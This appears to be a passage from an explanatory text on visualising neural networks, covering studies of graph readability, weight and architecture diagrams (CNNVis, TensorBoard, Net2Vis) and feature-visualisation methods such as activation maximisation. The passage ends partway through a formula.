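*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested matrices against node-and-edge diagrams on random networks of up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges. The seven tasks, listed in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014), were estimating the number of nodes, estimating the number of edges, and finding the most connected node, a node with a given name, an edge between two nodes, a common neighbour and a path. Above 20 nodes, participants did better with the matrix on most tasks. Path finding was the only task they consistently did better with the node-and-edge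 diagram. To follow a path in a matrix, the reader has to go from a column to the matching row and search again at each step, and so has to remember the route.

This experiment let participants highlight a node's neighbours by pointing at it, which should have made the lines easier to follow than in a printed diagram. Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) used still images and larger networks in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*. They also tested a third display, which puts every node on both of two parallel lines and draws each connection from left to right, so it looks much like two layers of a neural network. They recruited 150 people online and assigned about 50 to each display.

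| Task | Matrix | Node-and-edge diagram | Two parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a network to one of four types (500 nodes) | 92% | 54% | 86% |
| Count the clusters (500 nodes) | 77% | 81% | 66% |
| Choose the network with more connections (500 nodes) | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Decide whether a node has more incoming or outgoing links (50 nodes) | 80% | 72% | 81% |

The percentages are average accuracies. The small differences between the matrix and the node-and-edge diagram in the second and third tasks were not statistically significant. People using the parallel lines did well at recognising a general pattern, such as an X or a set of bands, but badly at judging how many connections there were, especially in dense networks, where the lines cover one another.

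Most of these questions were about the overall shape of a network, so people can learn something from a picture of 500 nodes even though they cannot trace a path through it. But in a fully connected layer, every possible connection is present, so the pattern of connections is known in advance. All the information is in the weights, and none of these experiments asked people to read weights.

Showing the weights as a matrix avoids crossing lines, but the matrix still needs a cell for every weight. The 78,400 weights between layers of 784 and 100 units fit comfortably on a screen. AlexNet has nearly 16.8 million weights between two neighbouring layers of 4,096 units each, which is about eight times the number of pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen.

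### What a better layout cannot fix

Even if a program could draw every connection in a large network without clutter, the diagram would not be much use to a reader who doesn't know what the units respond to. Such a reader might see a thick line from unit 212 in one hidden layer to unit 47 in the next and conclude only that the first unit strongly excites the second.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) likens reading weights without knowing what the units respond to to studying a compiled computer program, in which the instructions are all there but the variables have no names. As with Hinton diagrams, the first layer is an exception because its weights connect directly to the input. Voss and colleagues found that researchers often printed first-layer weights as pictures but rarely looked at those of later layers. Their own diagrams give later-layer weights context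 by placing a picture at each end of a connection, showing what the unit there responds to.

The thickness of a line can also mislead. If a hidden unit's activation function only replaces negative net inputs with zero, its bias and incoming weights can be multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights divided by ten without changing the network's output for any input. The unit's activation becomes ten times as large, but its effect on the next layer stays the same. In the drawing, however, the lines into the unit become ten times as thick and the lines out of it a tenth as thick.

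The position of a hidden unit within its layer is arbitrary too. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the network still computes the same function. Even a layer of ten hidden units can therefore be drawn in 3,628,800 equally correct orders.

Convolutional layers raise a different problem because they reuse their weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights (11 by 11 pixels in three colours), and applies each filter at 3,025 positions. Its 34,848 weights therefore produce about 105 million connections, and a drawing with a line for every connection would repeat each weight 3,025 times.

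Drawing each channel as one unit, with a single line between two channels, simplifies the diagram, but each line then represents a whole grid of weights. The thickness of a line cannot show how those weights are arranged, which is what matters. For example, the nine weights of the vertical-edge filter described earlier average zero, so a line that showed the average would disappear, even though the filter responds strongly to the right kind of edge.

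In transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, some of the connection strengths are not stored in the network at all. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, each token takes in information from itself and, in most language models, from the tokens before it. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the receiving token and another list, called a key, for each token it can draw on. The share that token *i* takes from token *j* is

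*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₗ / √*d*)

Here *q*ᵢ is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key and *d* is the length of each list. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives each token a score. The rest of the formula turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

Training fixes the weights that produce the queries and keys, but the shares also depend on the text. If a token draws on two others whose scores, after division by √*d*, are 2 and 0, the shares are 88% and 12%. In another text, the same weights might give scores of 0 and 2, which reverses the shares. A diagram of these connections is therefore valid for only one text. It is also large, because a text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 shares for each attention head (a separate set of queries and keys), and each layer usually has many heads.

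### Effects that run through several layers

A line shows the direct effect of one unit on another, but a reader often wants to know how a unit affects something much later in the network. If three fully connected layers of 100 units lie between two units, a million paths connect them, and no single line shows their combined effect.

Voss and colleagues deal with this by calculating "expanded weights". They multiply the weights along each route, as Tzeng and Ma did, and add the results, ignoring the activation functions or replacing them with straight-line approximations. This can reveal a simple pattern. For example, one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to patches with a black-and-white centre. It takes input from several units that distinguish black and white from colour, and the expanded weights show that together they detect an absence of colour in the middle.

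But the method can also hide a real effect. Suppose an early unit has a weight of +1 to unit A and −1 to unit B, and both A and B have a weight of +1 to a later unit. The two routes contribute +1 and −1, so the expanded weight is 0. Suppose also that A and B replace negative net inputs with zero and have no other input or bias. When the early unit has an activation of 1, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so the later unit receives 1 even though the expanded weight is 0.

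Voss and colleagues found a case like this in InceptionV1. Some of its units detect places where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other. A later unit detects such boundaries whichever side the texture is on, so it takes input from detectors of both kinds. An earlier unit that responds to fine texture excites some of these detectors and inhibits others, so its influence on the later unit nearly cancels out in the expanded weights. To see what the texture unit does, a researcher has to look at particular inputs, or at least at the different cases separately.

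### CNNVis: clustering the units and bundling the lines

One way to keep the node-and-edge diagram is to draw fewer nodes and edges. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a program that does this, partly in response to the clutter in Tzeng and Ma's drawings. The paper's main example is a network with ten convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 1.05 million parameters. It sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, with an error rate of about 11.3%.

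The program first shortens the displayed network by dividing the layers into groups and showing one layer from each. Each group ends at a pooling layer, which shrinks the grid of activations, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The user can expand a group to see its other layers.

CNNVis then clusters the units in each layer. For every unit, it calculates the average activation on the training images of each class, so with ten classes each unit has a list of ten numbers. A standard clustering method groups units with similar lists, on the assumption that they have similar roles.

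Each cluster becomes a large rectangle filled with small pieces of real images. By default, each piece is the one that most strongly activates a particular unit, and its size shows the unit's importance, which the user can define in several ways. The user can also switch to a grid of average activations, with a row for each unit and a column for each class.

The connections take more work to display clearly. In their first version, Liu and colleagues drew each edge as a curve, and the machine-learning experts helping with the design complained about the clutter. The researchers then tried two existing methods that bundle lines by their position on the page. Bundling reduced the clutter but combined weights of very different sizes, and the experts mainly wanted to see the large ones.

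The final version calculates two strengths for each pair of clusters, the average of the positive weights between them and the average of the negative ones, because strong excitation and inhibition could cancel out in a single average. The program finds the largest strength in the layer, positive or negative, and selects the others of the same sign that are close to it. Among these, it looks for a set of lower clusters that all connect to the same set of upper clusters. It bundles their connections through a small rectangle between the layers, removes them from the list, and repeats this until the largest remaining strength falls below a threshold.

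Bundling saves a lot of space. If ten lower clusters all connect to ten upper ones, bundling replaces 100 separate connections with ten going into the rectangle and ten coming out. Green curves represent positive weights and red curves negative ones. CNNVis leaves out the weaker connections unless the user asks for them.

One expert used CNNVis to diagnose a failed training run. He had changed the network's output function and its measure of error, and training had stopped making progress. When he coloured the diagram's lines by how fast the weights were changing, most were nearly invisible. When he coloured them by the weights themselves, he saw that almost all the weights were negative. The grids of activations showed clusters of units that all had zero activation for every class, and these clusters were more common in the higher layers.

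The mostly negative weights explained the failure. The units could output only zero or positive numbers, so these weights gave the next layer mostly negative net inputs, which its units turned into zeros. A unit that always outputs zero gives the training procedure no signal for adjusting its weights, so they stop changing. The expert added layers that rescale the net inputs so they are no longer mostly negative, and the repaired network reached an error rate of 9.43%.

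This fault affected most of the network, so it was still visible after averaging. It is also a single case. Liu and colleagues evaluated CNNVis through case studies with experts from the team that had helped to design it, and three of the team's six members co-wrote the paper. They did not test whether people using another tool, or a simple list of average weights and activations, would have found the fault as quickly.

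CNNVis can lose finer details because it compares units by their average output for each class. A unit that outputs 1 for every picture of a car has the same average for that class as a unit that outputs 2 for half the cars and 0 for the rest. One might respond to wheels and the other to windscreens, but if their averages for the other classes also match, CNNVis treats them as the same. In a cluster made up mostly of stripe detectors, one expert found a unit that responded to a patch of colour, and moved it to another cluster by hand. He noticed it because its picture looked out of place, so he would have missed a misplaced unit whose picture resembled its neighbours'.

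Averaging the weights hides individual connections in the same way. Two clusters of 20 units have 400 connections between them. If one strong connection has a weight of 4 and the others have weights of 0.01, the average is about 0.02. The line is then as faint as if every weight were 0.02, and CNNVis may not draw it at all.

Weak connections can also be important, since a unit with a thousand active inputs and weights of 0.01 can receive as much from them together as from one input with a weight of 10. Voss and colleagues also focus on a unit's largest weights, because there are too many small ones to inspect in practice, and they admit they do not know how much of the network's behaviour depends on the rest.

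## Block diagrams of whole architectures

CNNVis grouped units into clusters but still showed a picture for each unit. Most published drawings of large networks leave the units out. One box stands for a whole layer, or for a module of several operations, and one line stands for all the connections between two boxes. This removes nearly all the lines and, with them, the crossings. *Net2Vis* (Bäuerle, van Onzenoodt and Ropinski, 2019) collected hundreds of published figures and found no architecture that needs crossing lines once each layer is a single shape.

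The *Lecture Notes in Deep Learning* from FAU, a German university, recommend drawing units and weights only for small components, for example to show how a convolutional layer differs from a fully connected one. They use blocks for anything larger. In *Blueprints Of Intelligence*, Schmitt sees the change from hand-drawn cells to flowcharts as a sign that the field was distancing itself from the human brain. That may be part of the reason, but the growth of networks would probably have forced the change anyway.

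### What a box and a line stand for

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) draws LeNet-5, a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits, as a row of stacked squares that get smaller and more numerous from left to right. Each square is a channel, which the paper calls a feature map. A few lines run from a small patch in one square to a point in the next layer, showing where a single unit gets its input. The network has 345,308 connections, so the reader has to imagine the same lines at every other position.

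The squares take up space according to how many units they contain, which is a poor guide to where the weights are.

| Layer | Shape in the figure | Units | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (convolution) | 6 squares of 28 × 28 | 4,704 | 156 |
| S2 (averaging) | 6 squares of 14 × 14 | 1,176 | 12 |
| C3 (convolution) | 16 squares of 10 × 10 | 1,600 | 1,516 |
| S4 (averaging) | 16 squares of 5 × 5 | 400 | 32 |
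| C5 (convolution) | a bar labelled 120 | 120 | 48,120 |
| F6 (fully connected) | a bar labelled 84 | 84 | 10,164 |

C5, drawn as a narrow bar, has 80% of the network's 60,000 trainable parameters, while C1, drawn as large squares, has about a quarter of one per cent. Only 60 of the 96 possible pairs of channels in S2 and C3 are connected, but a reader with only the figure would probably assume that all of them are. LeCun and colleagues left out the other 36 pairs to limit the number of connections and to force the channels in C3 to learn different features. They listed the connected pairs in a separate table.

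*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) draws AlexNet with three-dimensional boxes. The height and width of a box represent the grid of positions, and its depth represents the number of channels. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics processor, so two processors each ran half of it, and each half has its own row of boxes. Lines between the rows show where the halves exchange data. The third convolutional layer takes input from both halves of the second, but the fourth and fifth take input only from their own half.

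The figure therefore partly depicts the hardware. FAU's lecture notes place it beside another drawing of AlexNet that mainly shows the order of the convolution and pooling layers. Merging the two rows simplifies the picture, but a reader could then wrongly conclude that each filter in the fourth layer covers all 384 channels of the third, when it covers only 192.

Some of the numbers in the original AlexNet figure are also inconsistent. The input is 224 pixels wide, and the first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time. They fit in 54 positions across the image, but the figure shows 55, which would require extra pixels at the edges. The caption gives the first layer 253,440 units, but 96 channels of 55 by 55 make 290,400. Anyone rebuilding the network from the figure would need another source for the right values.

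In both of these figures, the shapes are activations and the operations take place between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reverses this in its transformer figure, where the boxes are operations, with labels such as "Feed Forward", and the arrows are activations. In the standard version of the network, each arrow carries a list of 512 numbers for every token.

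The network translates text, and the figure has one column for the encoder, which processes the original sentence, and another for the decoder, which produces the translation. Each column shows one layer marked "N×", meaning that the layer repeats *N* times, where *N* is 6. The encoder layer has one attention box and one feed-forward box, and the decoder layer has two attention boxes and one feed-forward box, so the five boxes represent 30 operations. Each feed-forward operation expands each list from 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrinks it back to 512, using about 2.1 million weights. Every token shares these weights, but each layer has its own set, so each feed-forward box represents about 12.6 million weights.

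Three arrows enter each attention box, for the queries, the keys and the values (the lists that attention mixes together according to its shares). In the encoder, all three come from the same place. In the decoder's second attention box, the keys and values come from the encoder, which is how the original sentence influences the translation. The arrows that go around a box are skip connections, which add the box's input to its output. Vaswani and colleagues drew the addition as part of a box labelled "Add & Norm", while *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses a plus sign in a circle.

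### Boxes that open on demand

Vaswani and colleagues could choose which operations to show, but a program that draws a network from its code starts with far more detail. TensorFlow, Google's software library for building networks, turns code into a dataflow graph, in which each node is an operation and each edge is data passing between operations. Three lines of code that create a grid of weights, fill it with zeros and log its values produce five nodes. The graph for training an image classifier similar to Inception has more than 36,000 nodes.

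*Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that simplifies dataflow graphs. The tool first removes constants and logging operations. Each of these connects to only one other node, so removing it does not break any path.

The tool then groups nodes by name. Programmers can name operations like files in folders. In an example from the tool's documentation, *TensorBoard*, three operations are named "hidden/alpha", "hidden/weights" and "hidden/biases". The user first sees one box labelled "hidden", and double-clicking it reveals the three nodes. Boxes can contain other boxes, so the first view may have only a few parts.

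The tool merges all the edges between two groups into one line. It lays out each group separately, so the rest of the diagram stays stable when the user opens one. Some nodes, such as the one that saves the network's state, connect to almost every layer. The tool moves these nodes to a side panel and replaces their lines with small icons. It also gives groups with the same internal structure the same colour, so two convolutional layers can match even though they have learned different filters.

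Because the connections come from the code that runs, the diagram can expose mistakes that a hand-drawn figure would hide. One user valued it for checking that a complicated program had built the intended network. The grouping, however, depends on the programmer. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues found that many users kept renaming nodes until the picture matched their own idea of the model, especially before sharing it. The feedback, gathered from a questionnaire at Google, mailing lists and online articles, is good evidence that people liked the tool, but it does not measure how well they understood their networks.

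Later, large transformers were too big for many tools of this kind. *Model Explorer* (Li and Jin, 2024) describes a newer Google program that keeps the nested boxes but calculates the layout inside a box only when the user opens it. It can display 50,000 nodes smoothly, although that demonstration used a random graph and tested only drawing speed. It can also colour nodes by measured values. In one example, users compared a compressed model with the original and traced the loss of quality to operations near the bottom of the graph.

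### What published figures contain

Bäuerle and colleagues studied the figures that researchers make, mostly by hand, for their papers. They searched all 7,988 main papers published from 2013 to 2019 at CVPR and ICCV, two leading computer vision conferences. They kept pages that had a figure and a line of text containing both "figure" and "architecture", then extracted the images and checked them by hand. This left 751 architecture figures. The search would have missed a figure with a caption such as "overview of our network".

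About 82% of the figures ran from left to right, and 63% merged several layers into larger blocks. Only 15% had a legend explaining what the blocks contained. Of the 464 figures with convolutional layers, 46% omitted the size of the grids, 57% the number of channels and 74% the size of the filters. Anyone rebuilding the network would need these numbers, though the paper's text may have supplied them. Half of the figures used three-dimensional shapes, but the third dimension rarely added any information.

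Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, studied diagrams in research on language. They found 40 diagrams in a random sample of 114 papers from eight conferences held between 2016 and 2018. One person checked each diagram for 24 features of content, such as whether it included an example input, and 45 features of drawing style, such as dotted arrows. No two diagrams had the same set of style features, and none used UML, the standard notation for software diagrams, or any other formal diagram language.

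The first of these results is weaker than it sounds. Even if two diagrams had an 85% chance of matching on each of the 45 style features, independently of the other features, they would match on all 45 in only about one pair in 1,500, and forty diagrams make only 780 pairs. The absence of any formal language is stronger evidence, because the researchers could have used one. The diagrams also had some elements in common. Arrows appeared in 92.5% of them, and 60% used an ellipsis to show that something continued.

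### The case for and against a standard notation

Architecture diagrams vary widely in style, although it would be easier for researchers to copy an existing style than to invent a new one. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models*, conclude that there must be a strong reason for this variety. They suggest that researchers want to emphasise different things. One diagram may show what each part does, another how the shape of the data changes, and another only the new part. The field also has no agreed list of components for diagrams, and it may be too young to have settled on one. This explanation fits the diagrams, but Marshall and colleagues inferred it largely from them and did not test it by asking researchers why they had drawn them that way.

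The best argument for a standard is that readers misunderstand the current diagrams. Marshall and colleagues discuss one from 2018 in which two circles stand for exactly two lists of numbers. Elsewhere, three circles stand for as many lists as the sentence has words. In their earlier interviews, one researcher took four circles to mean exactly four, and another thought there must be many more. Standard circuit diagrams help engineers avoid such confusion and reproduce each other's designs.

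Net2Vis is a proposed standard, at least for convolutional networks. It produces a figure from code written with Keras, a popular programming library. Each layer is a coloured shape whose width represents the number of channels. The height of its left side represents the size of the incoming grid, and the height of its right side the size of the outgoing one, so a layer that shrinks the grid tapers. A legend explains the colours. Net2Vis also replaces repeated sequences of layers with single blocks, which helped reduce one 50-layer network from 177 shapes to 21.

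Bäuerle and colleagues tested these figures on 16 people who had just finished a one-week course. Each person answered eight questions about nine architectures, using both the original figure and the Net2Vis version. Average accuracy was 70% with the original figures and 75% with Net2Vis. Accuracy improved most clearly in counting how often the network shrinks the grid, from 51% to 74%. Bäuerle and colleagues also report a significant improvement in counting the steps that add channels, but the test statistic they give is too small for the stated significance level. They found no significant difference on the other six questions.

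This is only modest support for a standard, because the questions were mostly about the properties that Net2Vis is designed to show, whereas the original figures often had another purpose. Any standard also has to leave things out. Net2Vis omits filter sizes, partly because a merged block may contain several, so it would not suit a paper about a new choice of filter size. It also has no symbol for AlexNet's division between two processors. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the variety is itself a problem. The test results suggest an easier remedy, which is for researchers to explain what the shapes and sizes in their own figures mean.

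### The same diagram before and after training

Even with a perfect standard, a block diagram would be the same for every network of one design, like the drawings of the two exclusive-or networks without their numbers. At the start of training, the standard transformer had random weights, so its output had nothing to do with the meaning of the sentence it received. After 100,000 training steps, it translated English into German better than any earlier system in Vaswani and colleagues' comparison. The figure is equally correct for the network before and after training, and for the one they trained to translate English into French.

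The diagram still shows some properties that hold for any weights. For instance, the label "Masked" on the decoder's first attention box means that the network cannot use later words of the translation to predict earlier ones. But the diagram does not show which of the available words the network has learned to use.

Vaswani and colleagues plotted the attention weights for sample sentences and found that different attention heads had clearly learned different tasks. Many heads' attention patterns seemed related to the grammar or meaning of the sentence. The standard transformer has 144 of these heads, which the architecture figure represents with three boxes.

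## Finding and making images that activate one unit

An architecture diagram does not show what an individual unit responds to. In the first layer of an image network, a picture of the unit's weights often shows this. For deeper layers, researchers search a dataset for images that strongly activate the unit, or make such images from scratch.

### First-layer filters

A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel and colour in its patch, so a program can display it as a small colour picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues displayed all 96 of AlexNet's filters this way, each as a picture of 11 by 11 pixels, and found stripes of various widths and directions, along with coloured blobs. In every training run, the filters on one of the two graphics processors were mostly insensitive to colour, while those on the other mostly responded to particular colours.

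These pictures can also reveal faults in a network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) noticed that AlexNet's first layer had many very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. Pictures of the second layer also showed artefacts, which they traced to the first filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the step to two pixels, and the network classified images more accurately.

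### Real images and their projections

Printed weights are much less helpful in deeper layers, where they no longer apply to pixels. The simplest way to study a deeper unit is to run many real images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called its dataset examples. For a convolutional channel, the program usually crops each image to the patch that produced the activation.

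Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of channels in a network much like AlexNet and displayed the nine image patches that activated each one most strongly. Second-layer channels responded to corners and coloured edges, and third-layer channels to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some fifth-layer channels to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions.

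A patch contains more than the unit responds to, so Zeiler and Fergus also projected each activation back to the pixels. They kept the chosen activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and then worked down through the network, reversing each operation:

- **Pooling.** If a pooling unit kept the largest of four activations, the program has recorded where that one was. It puts the value back there and fills the other three places with zeros.
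- **Activation function.** The program replaces negative values with zero, as the network does on the way up.
- **Convolution.** The program spreads each value over the filter's patch in proportion to the weights. A value of 2 and a filter of −1, 0 and 1 give −2, 0 and 2.

For one fifth-layer channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus tested their projections on three images by sliding a grey square over each one. The activation of the image's strongest channel fell sharply when the square covered the part that appeared in the projection. This is direct evidence that the projections showed the part of the image that activated the channel, though only for these three images.

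The projections get some of their detail from the original image, because the recorded pooling positions come from it. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that in a network without pooling layers, which has no such positions to record, the method produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. The remedy it proposes also uses information from the image, namely which units were active in the forward pass.

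*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes other drawbacks of dataset examples. The dataset may not contain the most informative images. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch activated it. The nine strongest images may all show one kind of thing even when the unit responds to several.

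### Activation maximisation

Instead of searching for an image, a program can make one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this method and called it activation maximisation. Its goal is the image *x* with the highest activation *a*(*x*) among all images of a given length:

*x*ₘₐₓ = arg max *a*(*x*), with ‖*x*‖ = ρ

"Arg max" means the input that gives the highest value. The length ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit on the length, a program could often raise the activation indefinitely by scaling up every pixel value.

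For example, take a linear unit with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and no bias. Its activation is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. If the input can have a length of at most 1, then (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 4, but the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The weights themselves have a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the activation is

*a* = 5 × ‖*x*‖ × cos(angle between the input and the weights)

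The unit's activation is highest when the input is as long as possible and points in the same direction as the weights, so the input that activates it most is the weights divided by 5. The same holds for any number of inputs, so the picture of a first-layer filter already shows the patch that activates it most, though the contrast may differ.

For deeper units, which are not linear, a program has to search for the answer. It starts with random pixels and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the activation:

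*x* ← *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*

The gradient ∂*a*/∂*x* lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel value increases, and η sets the size of the step. The program calculates the gradient as in training, but it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the pixel values so that the image's length as a vector matched the average for their dataset. They stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

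The linear unit's gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the first step leads to (2.5, 2), which becomes (0.78, 0.62) after rescaling to length 1. This raises the activation from 3 to 4.84. A second step, rescaled the same way, gives (0.66, 0.75) and an activation of 4.99.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network with three hidden layers, using handwritten digits and 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. The pictures for some third-layer units resembled digits, and those for others showed corners. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit, and to their surprise most led to roughly the same picture. They also fed the pictures back into the network and found that most activated their own unit much more than other units.

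When Erhan and colleagues used patches 20 pixels wide, however, the searches no longer all produced the same result. They suspected that the method had worked because the images were so simple, but hoped it would also suit convolutional networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) addressed the problem for these networks.

### Neuron, channel or class score

The program can maximise any number that the network computes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list the main choices. Maximising a single neuron in a convolutional layer changes only one patch of the image, while maximising a whole channel tends to fill the picture with copies of a pattern. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their pictures. (Maximising a whole layer gives the pictures known as DeepDream.)

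For a class such as "dog", the target can be either the class's logit or its probability. The logit is the score the network first calculates for the class. The network then uses the softmax function to turn the logits of all the classes into probabilities.

If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes and both have a score of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Raising the dog score to 5 increases the probability of "dog" to 95%, and so does lowering the cat score to −1 instead. An image that maximises the probability of "dog" may therefore show an absence of cats. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the score, but they acknowledge that this may be because the probability is harder to optimise.

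The score has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the other classes. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" too, sometimes more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The image then shows what activates the hartebeest unit, but not what distinguishes "hartebeest" from similar classes.

### Why the plain method produces noise

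On a deep convolutional network, plain gradient ascent usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show an example that AlexNet classifies as a bell pepper, although no person would recognise a pepper in it.

Part of the reason is that an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose raising any one of them by 1 would change a unit's activation by 0.01, up for some numbers and down for others. Changing every number by 0.1, in whichever direction increases the activation, would then raise it by about 150. That direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so the result can look like noise. The same process can turn a photograph of a school bus into an almost identical one that a network labels "ostrich". Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

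The network's architecture also creates patterns in the gradient. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the others lie under one. In two dimensions, a pixel can lie under one, two or four positions. Other things being equal, the gradient is up to four times as large at some pixels as at their neighbours, and these differences form a regular grid. Olah and colleagues consider such checkerboards an important source of the noise, but say that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

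### Penalties on fine detail

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural images from the activation:

*x*ₘₐₓ = arg max [ *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) ]

*R* is the regulariser, and λ sets its strength. Many versions of *R* add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. Blurring the image slightly at every step also reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels.

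But 0, 0, 1, 1 is a sharp edge, and its penalty is still three times that of the smooth ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1. These methods therefore suppress real edges along with noise. A bilateral filter reduces the problem by blurring within areas while preserving the edges between them.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers to produce more recognisable pictures, but an image for "bell pepper" might still contain pieces of several peppers instead of one whole pepper. The picture alone doesn't show why, but Nguyen and colleagues note two possible explanations. The network may have learned only local signs of a pepper, such as shiny green skin, or adding more pieces may be easier for the search than arranging them.

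### Random shifts and rotations

A second remedy is to move the image slightly before each step, so that the program searches for an image that activates the unit in many positions. Suppose a unit has the weights +1, −1, +1, −1. The input 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 2, but if the stripes shift by one pixel, the input becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and gives −2. The average over the two positions is 0, so these stripes no longer raise the unit's activation. Broader patterns change less when they move by a pixel.

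Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They chose new amounts at each of 2,560 steps. These transformations favour features that survive them, so the result is less informative about a unit that depends on exact alignment.

### Fourier coordinates and separate colours

Any image is a sum of striped waves, from broad bands to stripes one pixel wide. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains, and the inverse transform *F*⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Olah and colleagues let the program adjust the waves directly:

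*x* = *F*⁻¹(*w* ⊙ *z*)

The program changes the numbers *z*, and ⊙ multiplies each by a fixed scale from *w*. Natural images contain much more of the broad waves than of the fine ones, so the broad waves get larger scales.

If a broad wave has a scale of 10 and a fine one a scale of 1, the same change in *z* alters the broad wave in the image ten times as much. Other things being equal, the gradient for the broad wave's *z* is also ten times as large, so plain gradient ascent changes the broad wave 100 times as fast as the fine one.

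Colours need a similar adjustment. In photographs, a pixel with a lot of red usually also has a lot of green and blue, because it is bright. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and switched to uncorrelated colour coordinates.

The new coordinates change which images the search reaches first but, unlike a penalty, do not change which image has the highest activation. Fine patterns can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different answer. The pictures looked much better, but the team was wary of calling the comparison fair because each version needs its own settings.

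In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used Fourier coordinates to make images for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of small patches. For the class "ladybug", all four networks gave red and black spotted patterns. The transformer's images were more diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to its use of attention. They compared the images by eye, so the difference could also come from how well the method suits each network.

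### Learned image priors

A prior is an assumption about what images normally look like. The smoothness penalty is a simple one, and a program can learn a much better one from photographs. In the method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator network *G* learns to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The program then searches for the best code *h* instead of the best pixels:

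*h*ₘₐₓ = arg max [ *a*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*) ]

The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through the generator. The pictures show whole objects in natural colours because the generator has learned to produce such images.

The main objection to using a learned generator is that it may add details of its own to the image. If an image for a "candle" unit shows a candle on a table, the table may come from the generator. A stronger prior gives a more natural image but makes it less clear what came from the network under study. Olah and colleagues place all the methods on a scale from no regularisation, which gives adversarial noise, to dataset examples, which are natural but contain whatever else was in the photograph. Penalties and random shifts are near the weak end of the scale, and learned priors are near the strong end.

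Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a model that predicts human brain activity from video. They avoided learned priors because a face-shaped picture made with a generator might reflect only what the generator had learned about faces. They used Fourier coordinates instead, and their pictures for a brain area that responds to faces still contained eyes, noses and mouths. These pictures are better evidence than a generator's would be that the model itself had learned the area's preference, although Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five pictures in their main figure with the clearest face their program had produced.

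The best of these pictures raised the predicted activity to 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph. The comparison included only one photograph and one line drawing, but the fourfold difference suggests that the picture shows an exaggerated face rather than a typical one.

### Several images for one unit

Different random starting points often lead to similar pictures, even when a unit responds to a range of things. Olah and colleagues therefore make several images at once and add a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing. For each image, they calculate

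*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ

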